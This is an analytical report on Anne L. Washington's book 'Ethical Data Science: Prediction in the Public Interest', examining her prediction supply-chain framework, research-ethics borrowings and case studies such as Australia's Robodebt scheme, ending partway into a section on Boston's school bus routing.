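# Anne L. Washington's book Ethical Data Science: Prediction in the Public Interest

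## What does the book argue, and why does it treat prediction as a public concern?

*Ethical Data Science: Prediction in the Public Interest* (2023) is Anne L. Washington's book about computer systems that make predictions about people, and about the organisations that own those systems. Oxford University Press published it in a series on technology law and policy. Washington argues that companies and governments build predictions for their own purposes and that the resulting mistakes fall mostly on people with little power. She thinks outsiders can put this right only if they can follow and question each step in making a prediction.

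Washington is a computer scientist and librarian who spent many years at the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of the US Congress. She was teaching data policy at New York University when the book came out, and she moved to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy in 2025, according to her profile there.

Washington places the book in public interest technology, a young field that does technical work for people whom markets and governments serve badly. The name is modeled on public interest law, in which lawyers represent people who could not otherwise afford a lawyer.

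### What a predictive algorithm does

Washington defines an algorithm as a computer routine that follows a set of rules and so gives consistent results. A predictive algorithm uses large amounts of data about the past to estimate the probability of a future event. A search engine uses one to guess the next word of a query, and if the guess is wrong, the user has to press another key. In another of her examples, a tenant may face eviction because a selfie fails to match the photograph on a driver's licence.

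The tenant's case doesn't quite fit the definition, because the software estimates whether two pictures show the same person now rather than forecasting anything. Exam software that flags students for cheating when the room is dim does something similar. The book often uses "prediction" loosely, as data scientists do, to mean any estimate of something unknown made from data about known cases. This does little to weaken Washington's argument, since she is concerned with organisations that act on an estimate as though it were a fact.

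People have always consulted oracles, but Washington thinks digital predictions differ in that they narrow a person's choices in the present. Once a shop's software predicts that a shopper prefers yellow shirts, it shows the shopper only yellow ones. Any shirt the shopper then buys will be yellow, and the sales record will seem to confirm the prediction.

### From control of the data to a question of policy

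Washington starts with who can make such predictions. She writes that a data scientist working alone seldom has the resources, and almost never has the authority, to apply a result to a large population, while governments, corporations, universities and associations have both. Sean Gordon, a former data protection officer, adds a statistical reason in his Law Gazette review, *Creating algorithms that serve the public good*. He writes that a pattern needs a great deal of data to have any validity, and often only large organizations can collect that much. Even inside these organizations, the people who write the code are constrained by budgets, contracts and trade secrets, and only a few executives understand the business model that the code serves.

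Small groups can make predictions too, though hardly on the scale of a bank or a tax office, so large institutions do not fully control prediction. Washington imagines nonprofits downloading the lists of political donors that the US government publishes for free, and using them to predict who might give to their own cause.

Of the organisations that dominate prediction, businesses answer to their clients and shareholders, and government agencies may do only what their statutes allow. Washington makes the stronger claim that neither has a moral obligation to provide a social good beyond its core mandate. That is easier to accept of a company than of a government. Data & Society's *What Is the Public Interest?*, a recorded conversation in which Washington took part, starts from the premise that governments serve citizens rather than customers and care about more than return on investment. A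 welfare agency's core mandate is itself a social good, so her criticism of governments has to be narrower. In places it is, as when she argues that partisan aims and the need to save money can leave some citizens with worse access to services than others.

These purposes shape the predictions through what Washington calls "administrative preferences", choices that suit the organisation running the system. A team uses the data it can easily get, copies a model that is already popular, compares people on whatever is easy to compare, and tunes the result for the most powerful. A team could make all these choices in good faith and still produce a system that works for people who fit the usual case but fails for everyone else.

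The errors fall on people who don't fit the usual case well. For example, when an identity check blocks a legitimate claim for unemployment benefits, the person who lost the job can't take the claim to a competing office. Washington told the Sanford School that she became more interested in the subject at a privacy event, where her peers described using such tools smoothly and she had not had the same experience.

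Before the book, Washington wrote in a 2022 op-ed in The Hill, *Public interest technology must be for everyone*, that a consumer company can do well by satisfying a chosen 80 percent of people, while a public system has to reach 100 percent. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements. A system that works in 95 percent of cases would fail about 17 million people if applied to the whole US population.

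Washington therefore concludes that society should treat a prediction less like a machine and more like a policy decision, and ask who gains and who loses. She writes that policy ideally maximises benefits and minimises harm. Many bad systems would meet that standard taken alone, because a modest benefit to 95 percent of people can outweigh a severe harm to 5 percent when the two are simply added up. Her argument also needs a rule about how benefits and harms are distributed. She supplies part of one when she asks designers to prepare for rare situations and forgotten populations, but she does not specify how much speed or money the majority should give up for this.

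### Putting people on one scale

A prediction about one person rests on a comparison with other people, and Washington thinks that comparison needs scrutiny. She takes the idea from the sociologist Wendy Espeland. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, defined commensuration as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". Money, for example, puts a sandwich and a house on one scale. Friendships are hard to compare this way, because each has its own value that no standard unit captures.

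Tenant scores (the example is not Washington's) illustrate the power involved in prediction. The company that produces a score must decide whether to treat a payment missed during a hospital stay the same as one missed through carelessness. If it treats them differently, it must find data to tell them apart. Either way, the company decides which differences between people matter, and landlords act on the score even though tenants had no say in that decision.

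In *What's New with Numbers?*, a later review of research on quantification, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) explain that every measurement depends on an earlier agreement about categories. Once someone has combined measurements into an index or a ranking, people use the number far from where it was produced and tend to credit it with a precision it may lack. Rulers have long used such numbers. In the seventeenth century, William Petty championed "political arithmetic" as crucial to England's efforts to colonise Ireland. The review also describes a shift in research that bears on prediction. Researchers once studied how crime statistics describe a country, but some now study how police forces use them to decide where to send officers.

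Washington draws a stronger conclusion than this literature supports. She writes that sorting people into groups by their behaviour will always have a social consequence, because differences can serve as a tool of coercion. That differences can be used this way does not show that sorting always has a consequence, and Mennicken and Espeland caution against any single account of what quantification does. A common scale may also help the weaker party. *Public Interest*, Washington and Cheung's 2024 essay for Data & Society's collection *Keywords of the Datafied State*, cites life expectancy in two parts of New York City a few blocks apart, 71.2 years in East Harlem and 89.9 on the Upper East Side. Without a common scale, nobody could state that gap or ask the city to close it.

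### When an organisation's interest and the public's part ways

A sceptic could accept most of this and still deny that the public is harmed. Bakers act on their own incentives, and people still get decent bread. Competition punishes firms that treat customers badly, voters can remove a government, and regulators can forbid the worst practices. Remarks scattered through Washington's opening pages together form a reply to this objection.

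Washington calls predictive data science "a wholesale business", in which the person a prediction concerns is often not the person who buys it. In her example, a free email service counts the words in its users' messages and sells advertising to companies interested in those words. Competition between such services for advertisers will improve the product for advertisers, but it helps users only as far as someone in the transaction needs to keep them happy. The maker of a spellchecker, by contrast, has good reason to serve users well, because they see the mistakes and can switch it off.

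Voters can hold governments accountable for these systems, but only after the harm is done. Washington notes that Australians voted out the party behind Robodebt, the automated system used from 2016 to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. By then the system had already accused its victims. If a system works in the usual case, the people it misjudges are also likely to be a minority of voters, and a government may profit from misjudging them. Washington and Cheung report that Michigan netted over $60 million through MiDAS, a program that assumed most unemployment claims were fraudulent and garnished the taxes of people out of work. An agency that gains money this way has a financial reason not to look for its own errors.

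Washington concedes the most to sceptics when she discusses regulation, perhaps without meaning to. She recalls that governments began to inspect food factories when people stopped buying sausages from the neighbourhood butcher, and that safety rules removed harmful food while leaving room for innovation and scale. Her analogy implies that private incentives and public welfare can coexist under the right rules. She argues that prediction lacks such rules, and calls the markets in data "unregulated and unmonitored". That description is too sweeping for the European Union, whose General Data Protection Regulation she mentions as an attempt to set limits.

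The book's argument that self-interest leads to public harm is strongest when the people concerned neither buy the prediction nor can refuse it, and when the organisation loses little by being wrong about them. Welfare claims, exams and job applications often meet these conditions. The argument is much weaker for film recommendations, which mostly don't.

### Whose interest counts as public

In an essay published the year after the book, Washington and Joanne Cheung define the public interest, a phrase from the book's subtitle, by the priorities and infrastructure that promise "a thriving, safe society". People share roads, laws and digital systems with their neighbours in good faith, and in return expect less collective harm and some benefit for all. Not everyone benefits in the same direct way. Residents without children, for example, help to pay for schools because the whole population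 has a stake in the next generation. Washington and Cheung contrast the public interest with competing financial, political, property and ideological interests, any of which may be presented as the public interest.

Central Park is their main case of such borrowing. New York's elite wanted a park to match those of European capitals, and the park's planners took part of the 775 acres from Seneca Village, a community of free Black landowners. The state required "persons of color" to own at least $250 worth of property to vote, so owners who lost their land also lost the vote. Washington and Cheung say that 10 of the city's 100 eligible Black voters lived in the village. (They also date the village's founding to after the Civil War, which cannot be right, since they say construction of the park began in 1857.) Data can do similar damage. Bengaluru, in India, won wide praise for putting its land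 titles online in 2006, but the researcher Bhuvaneswari Raman then documented how the digital records made it easier to steal land from owners with little technical expertise.

The book contrasts these with the curb cut, the small ramp between pavement and street. Disability advocates in Berkeley installed one without a permit in the 1970s, and ramps later became a legal requirement. People with pushchairs and luggage now use them too. Serving people at the margin can improve a design for everybody, but not automatically. Early curb cuts caused trouble for people with poor sight until designers added raised bumps to mark the edge.

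Washington and Cheung derive a test from cases like these. A project in the public interest has a broad base of support, benefits more than one group, and also harms more than one group. The last requirement matters because harm that falls on a single group, as it did at Seneca Village, is a sign that the project serves someone else's interest. A fraud detector that helps only the budget and harms only benefit claimants would fail the test. The test is better for exposing bad claims than for choosing between decent ones, because it gives no way to weigh one group's loss against another's gain. Broad support is also an awkward criterion for Washington and Cheung, who distrust majorities.

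Their later article, *Towards defining the public interest in technology* (2024), applies the same thinking to public interest technology as a field. Washington and Cheung describe it as a capability of government, a professional practice and a subject of critical study, and they want its practitioners to acknowledge conflicts of interest. Their professional model is again law. In 1905 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, complained that the best legal talent served industrialists, which left courts hearing one strong side. According to Washington and Cheung, little came of his idea for decades, until law-school clinics, nonprofit organisations and a 1974 federal grant programme gave it institutional support, and technology would need similar support. That support would not be enough, because a legal aid lawyer also has a client and a court in which to answer the other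 side. A data scientist usually works for the organisation that makes the prediction, and the person it concerns often has no hearing at which a rival expert could speak.

### The answer and its conditions

In the introduction, Washington asks whether prediction can ever serve the public interest and answers, "Yes, it can," but with conditions. People with other kinds of expertise must join the data scientists, because a calculation can be correct and still offend what a community thinks fair. Designers must work for outliers and for the least profitable cases. The process must also be open to inspection. She compares data science to a smoothie, whose ingredients nobody can identify by looking at the glass, and observes that data scientists rarely work in an open kitchen. To make the process visible, she traces the prediction supply chain, the sequence of steps and organisations that turns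 data about people into a prediction.

The conditions don't fully address the problem the book diagnoses. If the trouble lies in who pays for predictions, involving historians and philosophers doesn't change who pays. Washington seems aware of this. She describes most of the book as an effort to improve existing systems step by step, and leaves the possibility of data science outside the control of large organisations for the last chapter.

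## How does the prediction supply chain show where a prediction can harm people?

Some data scientists call the path from raw data to a prediction a "pipeline" or a "life cycle". Washington prefers "supply chain", because the other names draw attention mainly to the technical steps. A supply chain also has business partners, contracts and prices, and each partner has its own reasons for what it passes on. She insists that the phrase is literal, since companies buy data about people, process it and sell it, and the data becomes more valuable along the way.

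Washington also borrows the idea of traceability from supply chains. A product is traceable if people can find out where each part came from and who changed it. Buyers of athletic clothing once demanded that subcontractors name their suppliers, which exposed labour violations. Students protested over working conditions in the factories that made their universities' logo clothing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines to help companies check the sources of minerals from conflict zones. Washington hopes that traceability can improve predictions too.

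Disclosure will be harder to get for predictions. Students could embarrass a university or refuse to buy the sweatshirt, but the buyer of a prediction is often an insurer or an employer, who may prefer not to know where the data came from. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about AI software: some disclosures will probably happen only when regulation or contracts require them. To avoid exposing trade secrets, it suggests that each supplier sign a statement about a component's origins that a computer can verify. A data broker could certify that a profile contains no medical records without handing over the profile. The record would have to cover both files and decisions, such as what test score to require before releasing a model.

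### Checking the factory or the sausage

Washington argues for examining production because it is hard to find out afterward what went into an algorithm. Without traceability rules, outsiders have to take the finished product apart, and technologists who tried this had modest success. The harm may also have already happened by then. She compares audits to a forensic analysis of poisonous hot dogs, when food regulation could have kept the poison out.

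One medical case partly supports her. In 2017 Epic, a large US health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed a score between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of US hospitals used the tool. A 2021 study then found a score of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Washington objects to this kind of delay, in which the check came four years after the release. But even with a full record of how Epic built the tool, someone would still have had to measure how well it worked in a new hospital.

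Audits can also test for the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) notes that makers of hiring software advertise the bias audits they have passed but, as far as he knows, have never let independent researchers test whether their scores predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate, one such product sharply raised the candidate's score. This supports Washington's wish to question the design, but Narayanan worries more about what happens after release, when people need explanations and appeals. Prediction probably needs checks at both stages, just as food regulators inspect factories and also recall bad sausages.

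Tracing has practical limits even where outsiders can read the code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, lists "dead ends", places where a reader can no longer trace information to its source.

### The stages

Washington divides the production of a prediction into five stages, then turns to implementation, when an organisation starts to use the prediction on people. She pairs each of the five stages with a discipline whose way of thinking might help and an idea from research ethics, the rules and reviews that protect people who take part in scientific studies. This account of the stages is based on the chapter summaries in the book's introduction.

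| Stage | Technical task | Question | Research ethics | Think like a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Find and select data | Are the data suitable, and did people agree to this use? | Informed consent | Painter |
| Model | Turn a goal into something a computer can estimate | Is the goal plausible, and does the model capture it? | Justice | Historian |
| Compare | Decide which people are alike | Which differences count, and who decides? | Autonomy | Librarian |
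| Optimize | Set priorities among competing aims | What does the organisation give up for efficiency? | Trade-offs | Philosopher |
| Learn | Apply combined results more widely | Who benefits? | Beneficence | Architect |
| Implement | Use the prediction and monitor it | Who finds and corrects mistakes? | Accountability | (none) |

The historian is the most useful of these figures. Historians build a credible account from fragments and know that much is missing, and a person's purchase records are fragments too. Librarians keep a catalogue consistent while knowledge changes, and a good set of categories has to do much the same. The painter, who assembles materials with intent, is a less useful comparison because an inaccurate portrait harms nobody. Washington suggests the chef for the process as a whole, because a chef can be creative but must not poison anyone.

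Sean Gordon gave the book three stars out of five in his Law Gazette review. He thought the constant return to the supply chain might put off general readers, but that the case studies and references could justify the price for data protection lawyers. He describes Washington's advice as a way to make each link "as neutral as possible" towards any expected or desired outcome. This fits badly with the book, in which Washington calls scientific rigour only "seemingly neutral" and says that different choices at each stage could produce other workable results. Gordon may mean only that the client's wishes should not decide the answer in advance, and Washington would surely agree. Even so, a team that aims for neutrality could easily overlook the choices she wants it to defend.

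### Borrowing from research ethics

The ideas in the fourth column come mostly from two US documents. One is *The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a commission that Congress set up in 1974. Congress acted after the public learned that government doctors had withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. The report names three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

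*The Menlo Report* (2012) adapted these principles to research on information technology, especially computer security. It added a fourth, respect for law and public interest, which includes accountability. It also shifted attention from whether a study has human subjects to whether it could harm people. That suits prediction well, because a system can harm people whose data its makers never used. (Washington places the Belmont meeting in California and the Menlo group in 1993. The Belmont commission met at a Smithsonian conference centre in Maryland, and the Menlo Report came out of sixteen months of workshops, which does not fit a start in 1993.)

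Washington pairs stages with ethical principles only loosely. The Belmont Report applies respect for persons through informed consent, so the source and compare stages draw on the same principle. At the learn stage she asks who benefits, which the Belmont Report treats as a matter of justice, yet she pairs that stage with beneficence. The table works better as a set of prompts than as a rule about which principle belongs to which stage. A team that considered justice only while modelling would miss many questions of justice, including who benefits.

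Consent is the hardest idea to apply to predictive data science. The Menlo Report advises researchers not to treat consent for one purpose as valid for another, but predictive data science depends on reusing data outside their original context. Washington adds that data pass between organisations, countries and languages over many years, and that no standard exists for explaining why a project cut three million observations to thirty thousand. It is also often impossible to ask everyone for consent. The Menlo Report gives the example of a study of traffic on a major internet link, which carries the messages of millions of people.

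US rules let an ethics board waive consent when obtaining it is impractical, but only if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. A company that used personal data to raise someone's insurance premium would struggle to meet the first two of these three conditions.

But the company doesn't have to meet them. The Belmont Report defines research as an activity that tests a hypothesis and contributes to general knowledge, and pricing a policy does neither. Washington acknowledges that ethics regulation exists to monitor biomedical and behavioural researchers at institutions, and that much of data science falls outside it. She can apply the same questions to the company's work, but no review board can stop that work before it begins.

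### An exercise bike in the supply chain

In Washington's example, insurers use shopping records to estimate a person's chance of disease, where they once relied on blood tests. Someone searches online for gym equipment and then buys an exercise bike, and the search engine, the shop and the bank each keep a record. A data broker buys records like these from many sources and sells combined profiles. An insurer buys the profiles of shoppers who exercise and adds its own information. If the buyer has a long commute, the insurer treats the bike as a sign of health risk. It counts people who bought no gym equipment as healthier if they live and work in the same zip code.

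The first concern is consent, since a shopper who buys a bike has hardly agreed to a health assessment. The purchase record may also mislead, because a bike bought as a gift reveals little about the buyer's health, and a broker can attach a purchase to the wrong person.

Someone should then ask what the insurer means by risk. Wang and colleagues describe Velogica, a life-insurance tool that predicts either death or the customer letting the policy lapse, which may affect an insurer's profits but is not an illness. Their example of ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients for extra medical care, shows why Washington connects this stage with justice. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but had the software predict healthcare costs. People with poor access to care may have low healthcare costs even when they are very ill, so a tool like this can pass over some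 of the patients who need help most.

The comparison in the bike example is flawed because the two groups differ in their commutes as well as their purchases, so the commute could explain the entire difference in health. To find out whether the bike affects health, the insurer would have to compare long-distance commuters who bought one with long-distance commuters who didn't. Even a sound comparison would leave the question of autonomy, since many people live far from work only because they can't afford to live closer.

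The optimization step concerns the insurer's budget. Shopping records are presumably cheaper and quicker to get than blood tests, and some applicants would be glad to avoid having blood drawn. Velogica's developer advertises that fewer than 5 percent of applications need a human underwriter, the person who normally assesses the risk. The insurer can see this saving in its accounts, but it may never learn how many healthy people it has overcharged unless it checks. An outsider should therefore ask how many such errors the insurer accepted in exchange for the saving.

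The insurer then applies what it has learned to new customers. According to Gordon, Washington's ideal is that people who supply data should gain something from it. People the insurer judges healthy might get cheaper cover, but the person who bought the bike would be helping to improve a product that costs bike buyers more. If the pattern became widely known, some people might put off buying a bike, which would make the prediction less accurate and might harm their health.

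Finally, the buyer needs somewhere to complain. The insurer can blame the broker, and the broker can blame the bank. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier interviews in which AI engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. Traceability would help because it could identify the company that holds the wrong record, but the buyer would still need a rule requiring that company to correct it.

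The example also shows a problem with the framework. Washington's stages are tasks, but the links in a supply chain are organisations, and the two don't match one to one. The search engine, shop, bank and broker all work mainly at the source stage, while the insurer does nearly everything else. An investigator would need a list of tasks to find out what went wrong and a separate list of companies to find out who could fix it.

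### What the chain leaves out

Attard-Frost and Widder (2023), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, object that accounts of AI supply chains mostly follow data in one direction, from the people the data describe to the final user. They prefer the term "value chain" for a network where resources move both ways and participants value them differently. Money and knowledge travel back up the chain as data come down. A chain that consists only of data also omits the energy and water that AI systems consume and the minerals their hardware requires.

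Much of the first criticism doesn't apply to Washington, who puts commercial interests at the centre of her account. She could easily explain that the broker collects shopping records because insurers pay for them. The second criticism applies better, since the raw material in her summaries is everyday life and she includes no stage for electricity or mining. That omission matters more for training a large AI model, which uses a great deal of power, than for pricing one insurance policy, which probably uses very little.

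Attard-Frost and Widder also point out that a supply chain ends with the consumer, which in the bike example is the insurer. The person who bought the bike supplies data at the start and pays a higher premium after the chain has supposedly ended. Washington partly addresses this omission in her chapter on implementation, where she considers the people affected by the result.

### When to refuse

An insurer could answer every question in the table, publish the answers and still make a prediction it shouldn't. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), on AI agents in software engineering, argues that a trace establishes how things relate, but deciding whether a decision was justified takes further judgement. Washington questions whether predictive goals are plausible but, as far as her summaries show, sets no threshold at which a data scientist should refuse to predict.

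Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, come closer to one. They argue that an algorithm used for high-stakes decisions must at least be valid, meaning that it predicts what its makers think it predicts, fit the values of the people concerned, and stay reliable as conditions change. Validity comes first, because it is hard to judge whether a prediction is fair without knowing what it predicts. For example, courts want to know who will commit another crime, but developers often train their models on who gets arrested again. Arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that are about equally common across races, so a model that predicts arrests accurately can still be wrong about who will commit a crime.

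Coston and colleagues also criticise ethics checklists for assuming that an algorithm will normally be released. A team asks whether it has completed every step, when it should ask whether an algorithm belongs in this setting at all. A hurried team could misuse Washington's stages in the same way. But Coston and colleagues' criteria would not necessarily stop the insurer from pricing health insurance from shopping records. If bike purchases and commutes did predict illness, the model could pass the test of validity, and the objection to using it would have to come from values.

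Wang and colleagues go further, but about a narrower class of systems. They use "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an automated decision follows. (The tenant's selfie check falls outside this.) After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages they identified 47 examples, and they examined eight closely for seven flaws:

- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Setting higher bail for a risky defendant may itself make reoffending more likely.
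- The data often measure something other than what the organisation cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system judges. Some places that used one pretrial risk tool had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in its data.
- Events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method.
- Technical adjustments can't fix unequal performance between groups.
- Proper appeals cost money, which eats into the promised savings.
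- People change their behaviour to suit the system.

Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer justifies how it avoids these flaws. In the 2024 journal version, they say that the flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

Their evidence is stronger on how serious the flaws are than on how common they are. They chose the eight cases for their impact, and some of the evidence is circumstantial, often because developers disclose so little. The case for refusing predictions by default also depends on how they compare with whatever would replace them. Narayanan, a co-author, concedes elsewhere that traditional job interviews are not very effective either.

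Still, their default would create an incentive that Washington's framework lacks. Her framework relies on someone outside the insurer having the time and access to ask her questions. If the insurer had to justify the system before using it, it would need to trace its own data, and it would find it harder to do business with a broker that couldn't say where a profile came from.

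## Do the book's examples from government and business support its argument?

Washington works through one example at length, the Australian welfare system known as Robodebt. She mentions others in a sentence or two, among them Boston's school buses, COVID-19 phone apps and the Apple Card. Robodebt supports much of what she says about organisations, although several of her figures are wrong. The shorter examples need more correction.

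### How Robodebt turned annual income into a debt

Welfare recipients in Australia had to report their income every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on what they earned in it. The tax office had totals for longer periods. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first class-action settlement, the system spread the total on a person's tax record evenly over the fortnights of the job, then compared the result with what the person had reported.

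Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total of A$26,000 that year. In the other 13 fortnights, the worker earns nothing, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. If the tax record shows one job lasting the whole year, the system divides A$26,000 by 26 and counts A$1,000 as income in every fortnight. The worker then seems to have hidden A$13,000.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. For example, a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight might fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut it to A$50, so the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, when the true overpayment is zero.

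Averaging sometimes gives the right total. Under the same invented rule, someone who claims all year and alternates between earning A$400 and A$600 loses A$150 one fortnight and A$250 the next. Averaging gives earnings of A$500 and a loss of A$200 each fortnight, so the total is the same. The method fails when people claim for only part of the year, or when their earnings vary widely. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't line up. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking in 2017 that officials "can't possibly have done that".

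When the two figures differed, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income. People often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years before. If they sent too little evidence, the system treated the averaged income as true and issued a debt notice. The government could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts.

### Where the failures fall along the chain

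Washington dates the system to 2016, when the government launched it as the Online Compliance Intervention. Services Australia, the agency that runs welfare payments, traces it to a pilot in early 2015.

At the source stage, Washington blames an application form on which many people left the income question blank, so that the system relied on other agencies' data. But according to the court record, people had reported their fortnightly income, and the system overrode their reports with a figure covering a longer period. Even an accurate tax total could be unsuitable for working out what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Washington also writes that the algorithm itself caused overpayments, but its main fault was identifying overpayments that had never happened, as it did for the casual worker above.

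This report, not Washington, assigns the later failures below to her stages. It bases the assignments on the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

The modelling error was to assume steady earnings, and officials knew about it before the scheme began. According to the inquiry's account, which Beach (2026) quotes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, which required actual fortnightly income. Policy advisers there warned that the debts might be wrong.

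Washington's compare stage fits Robodebt less well, because she is concerned with how organisations compare people with one another, and Robodebt compared two records of the same person. Officials still had to decide what a mismatch meant, and they treated it as a debt unless the recipient proved otherwise, when they could have asked the employer about it.

The budget shows that the scheme was optimised for savings. The government expected its 2015 package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the inquiry found that pressure for savings passed down through the departments. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Holmes later recommended that agencies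 document the assumptions and data behind any such savings estimate.

At the learn stage, an organisation applies its results more widely. Robodebt expanded quickly, and by the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The agency learned little from the results. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. An appeal would have let a court settle the question, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method until November 2019. Holmes's recommendations include a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. Both belong to Washington's implementation stage.

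### The book's figures

Washington writes that the government wrongly accused 700,000 people over three years. Murphy puts the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000, over more than four years. Washington's figure is closer to the size of the whole class action, about 648,000 people, but the class action included many people whose debts the government had worked out from their own payslips and bank statements. Even some of the 433,000 owed something. A debt was unlawful if it rested on averaging alone, and the government argued in its defence that some of these people had been overpaid.

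She also writes that Australia spent A$1.8 billion on compensation in a case representing ten thousand people. The 2021 settlement was for A$112 million, including legal costs, and the class was about 65 times as large as she says. Before the settlement, the government had separately withdrawn A$1.763 billion in debts and promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected on them. The book's figure probably comes from coverage like *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021), which reported a settlement "worth $1.8 billion". More than half of that sum was debt that nobody had paid. About 394,000 people stood to share the A$112 million, or roughly A$280 each before legal costs.

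Washington is correct in her broader claim that the scheme cost the government more than it recovered. The government promised to refund everything it had collected through averaging, and it also paid compensation.

### What has happened since

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the system was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class used them to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

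The government settled in 2025 for up to another A$548.5 million, almost five times the first payment. Beach approved the deal in June 2026 and called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". Because the parties settled, no court has decided after a trial whether the officials committed the alleged wrong.

A$475 million of the new money is for compensation. People who repaid unlawful debts can receive A$1,750 without proving any loss, and those who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The settlement also covers a new group, people who developed a psychiatric illness as a result of the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

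About 125,000 people will share the money, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, and Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to protect the payments from tax and income tests. Beach expected the last individual assessments to be paid in July 2028. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that helped fund the litigation has gone to the appeals court over the A$35 million Beach awarded it.

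The old confusion about the totals also persists. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The withdrawn debts and the two settlements add up to A$2.42 billion, so this figure also seems to count debts the government never collected. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026 on six people Holmes had referred to it. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors because it lacked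 enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that Morrison was one of them.

This later history supports Washington's case for traceability better than her own account does. The claim was worth far more once outsiders could see who had known what, and when. But it took a large inquiry to find this out. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints Holmes's preface, gives the totals as 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents.

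### Was Robodebt a prediction at all?

A critic could object that Robodebt doesn't belong in a book about predictive data science. It divided one number by another, in a way the law didn't allow, rather than finding patterns in past cases or calculating probabilities. Government lawyers had spotted the legal problem without help from data scientists.

The objection is right about the technique, since Robodebt was a prediction only in the book's loose sense, an estimate of something unknown. But a better technique wouldn't have removed the legal problem. The court declared invalid a debt that officials had based solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. A machine-learning model that estimated nine out of ten fortnightly incomes correctly would still have produced only estimates, and it would have got two or three of a year's 26 fortnights wrong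 for the average person.

In the same judgment, Murphy thought that people had a weak case if an automated letter led them to send in payslips that showed a real overpayment. This suggests that an agency can properly use such an estimate as a reason to ask for evidence. Robodebt's designers instead treated it as proof of a debt. Washington's main concern is with organisations that act on estimates as though they were facts, so the case supports her.

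Robodebt supports less of the book than its prominence suggests. The data passed between two government agencies without a broker or a sale, so the case doesn't test her claims about the commercial trade in personal data. Those would have to rest on the insurance example. Robodebt also exposes a weakness in traceability, her remedy. Officials inside the government had already traced the fault to its source in 2014, and others kept it out of the Cabinet proposal. Traceability would have helped only if someone outside the two departments had been able to read the legal advice and stop the scheme. Holmes recommended that agencies attach such advice to budget proposals, and that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

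### Boston's school buses

Washington writes that a mathematically ideal plan for Boston's school buses "utterly failed in the court of public opinion", and that the city never put it into effect. This account treats two projects by the same researchers as one. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes an algorithm that plans routes once the schools' hours are fixed. Boston did use that algorithm, which allowed the city to run 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year.

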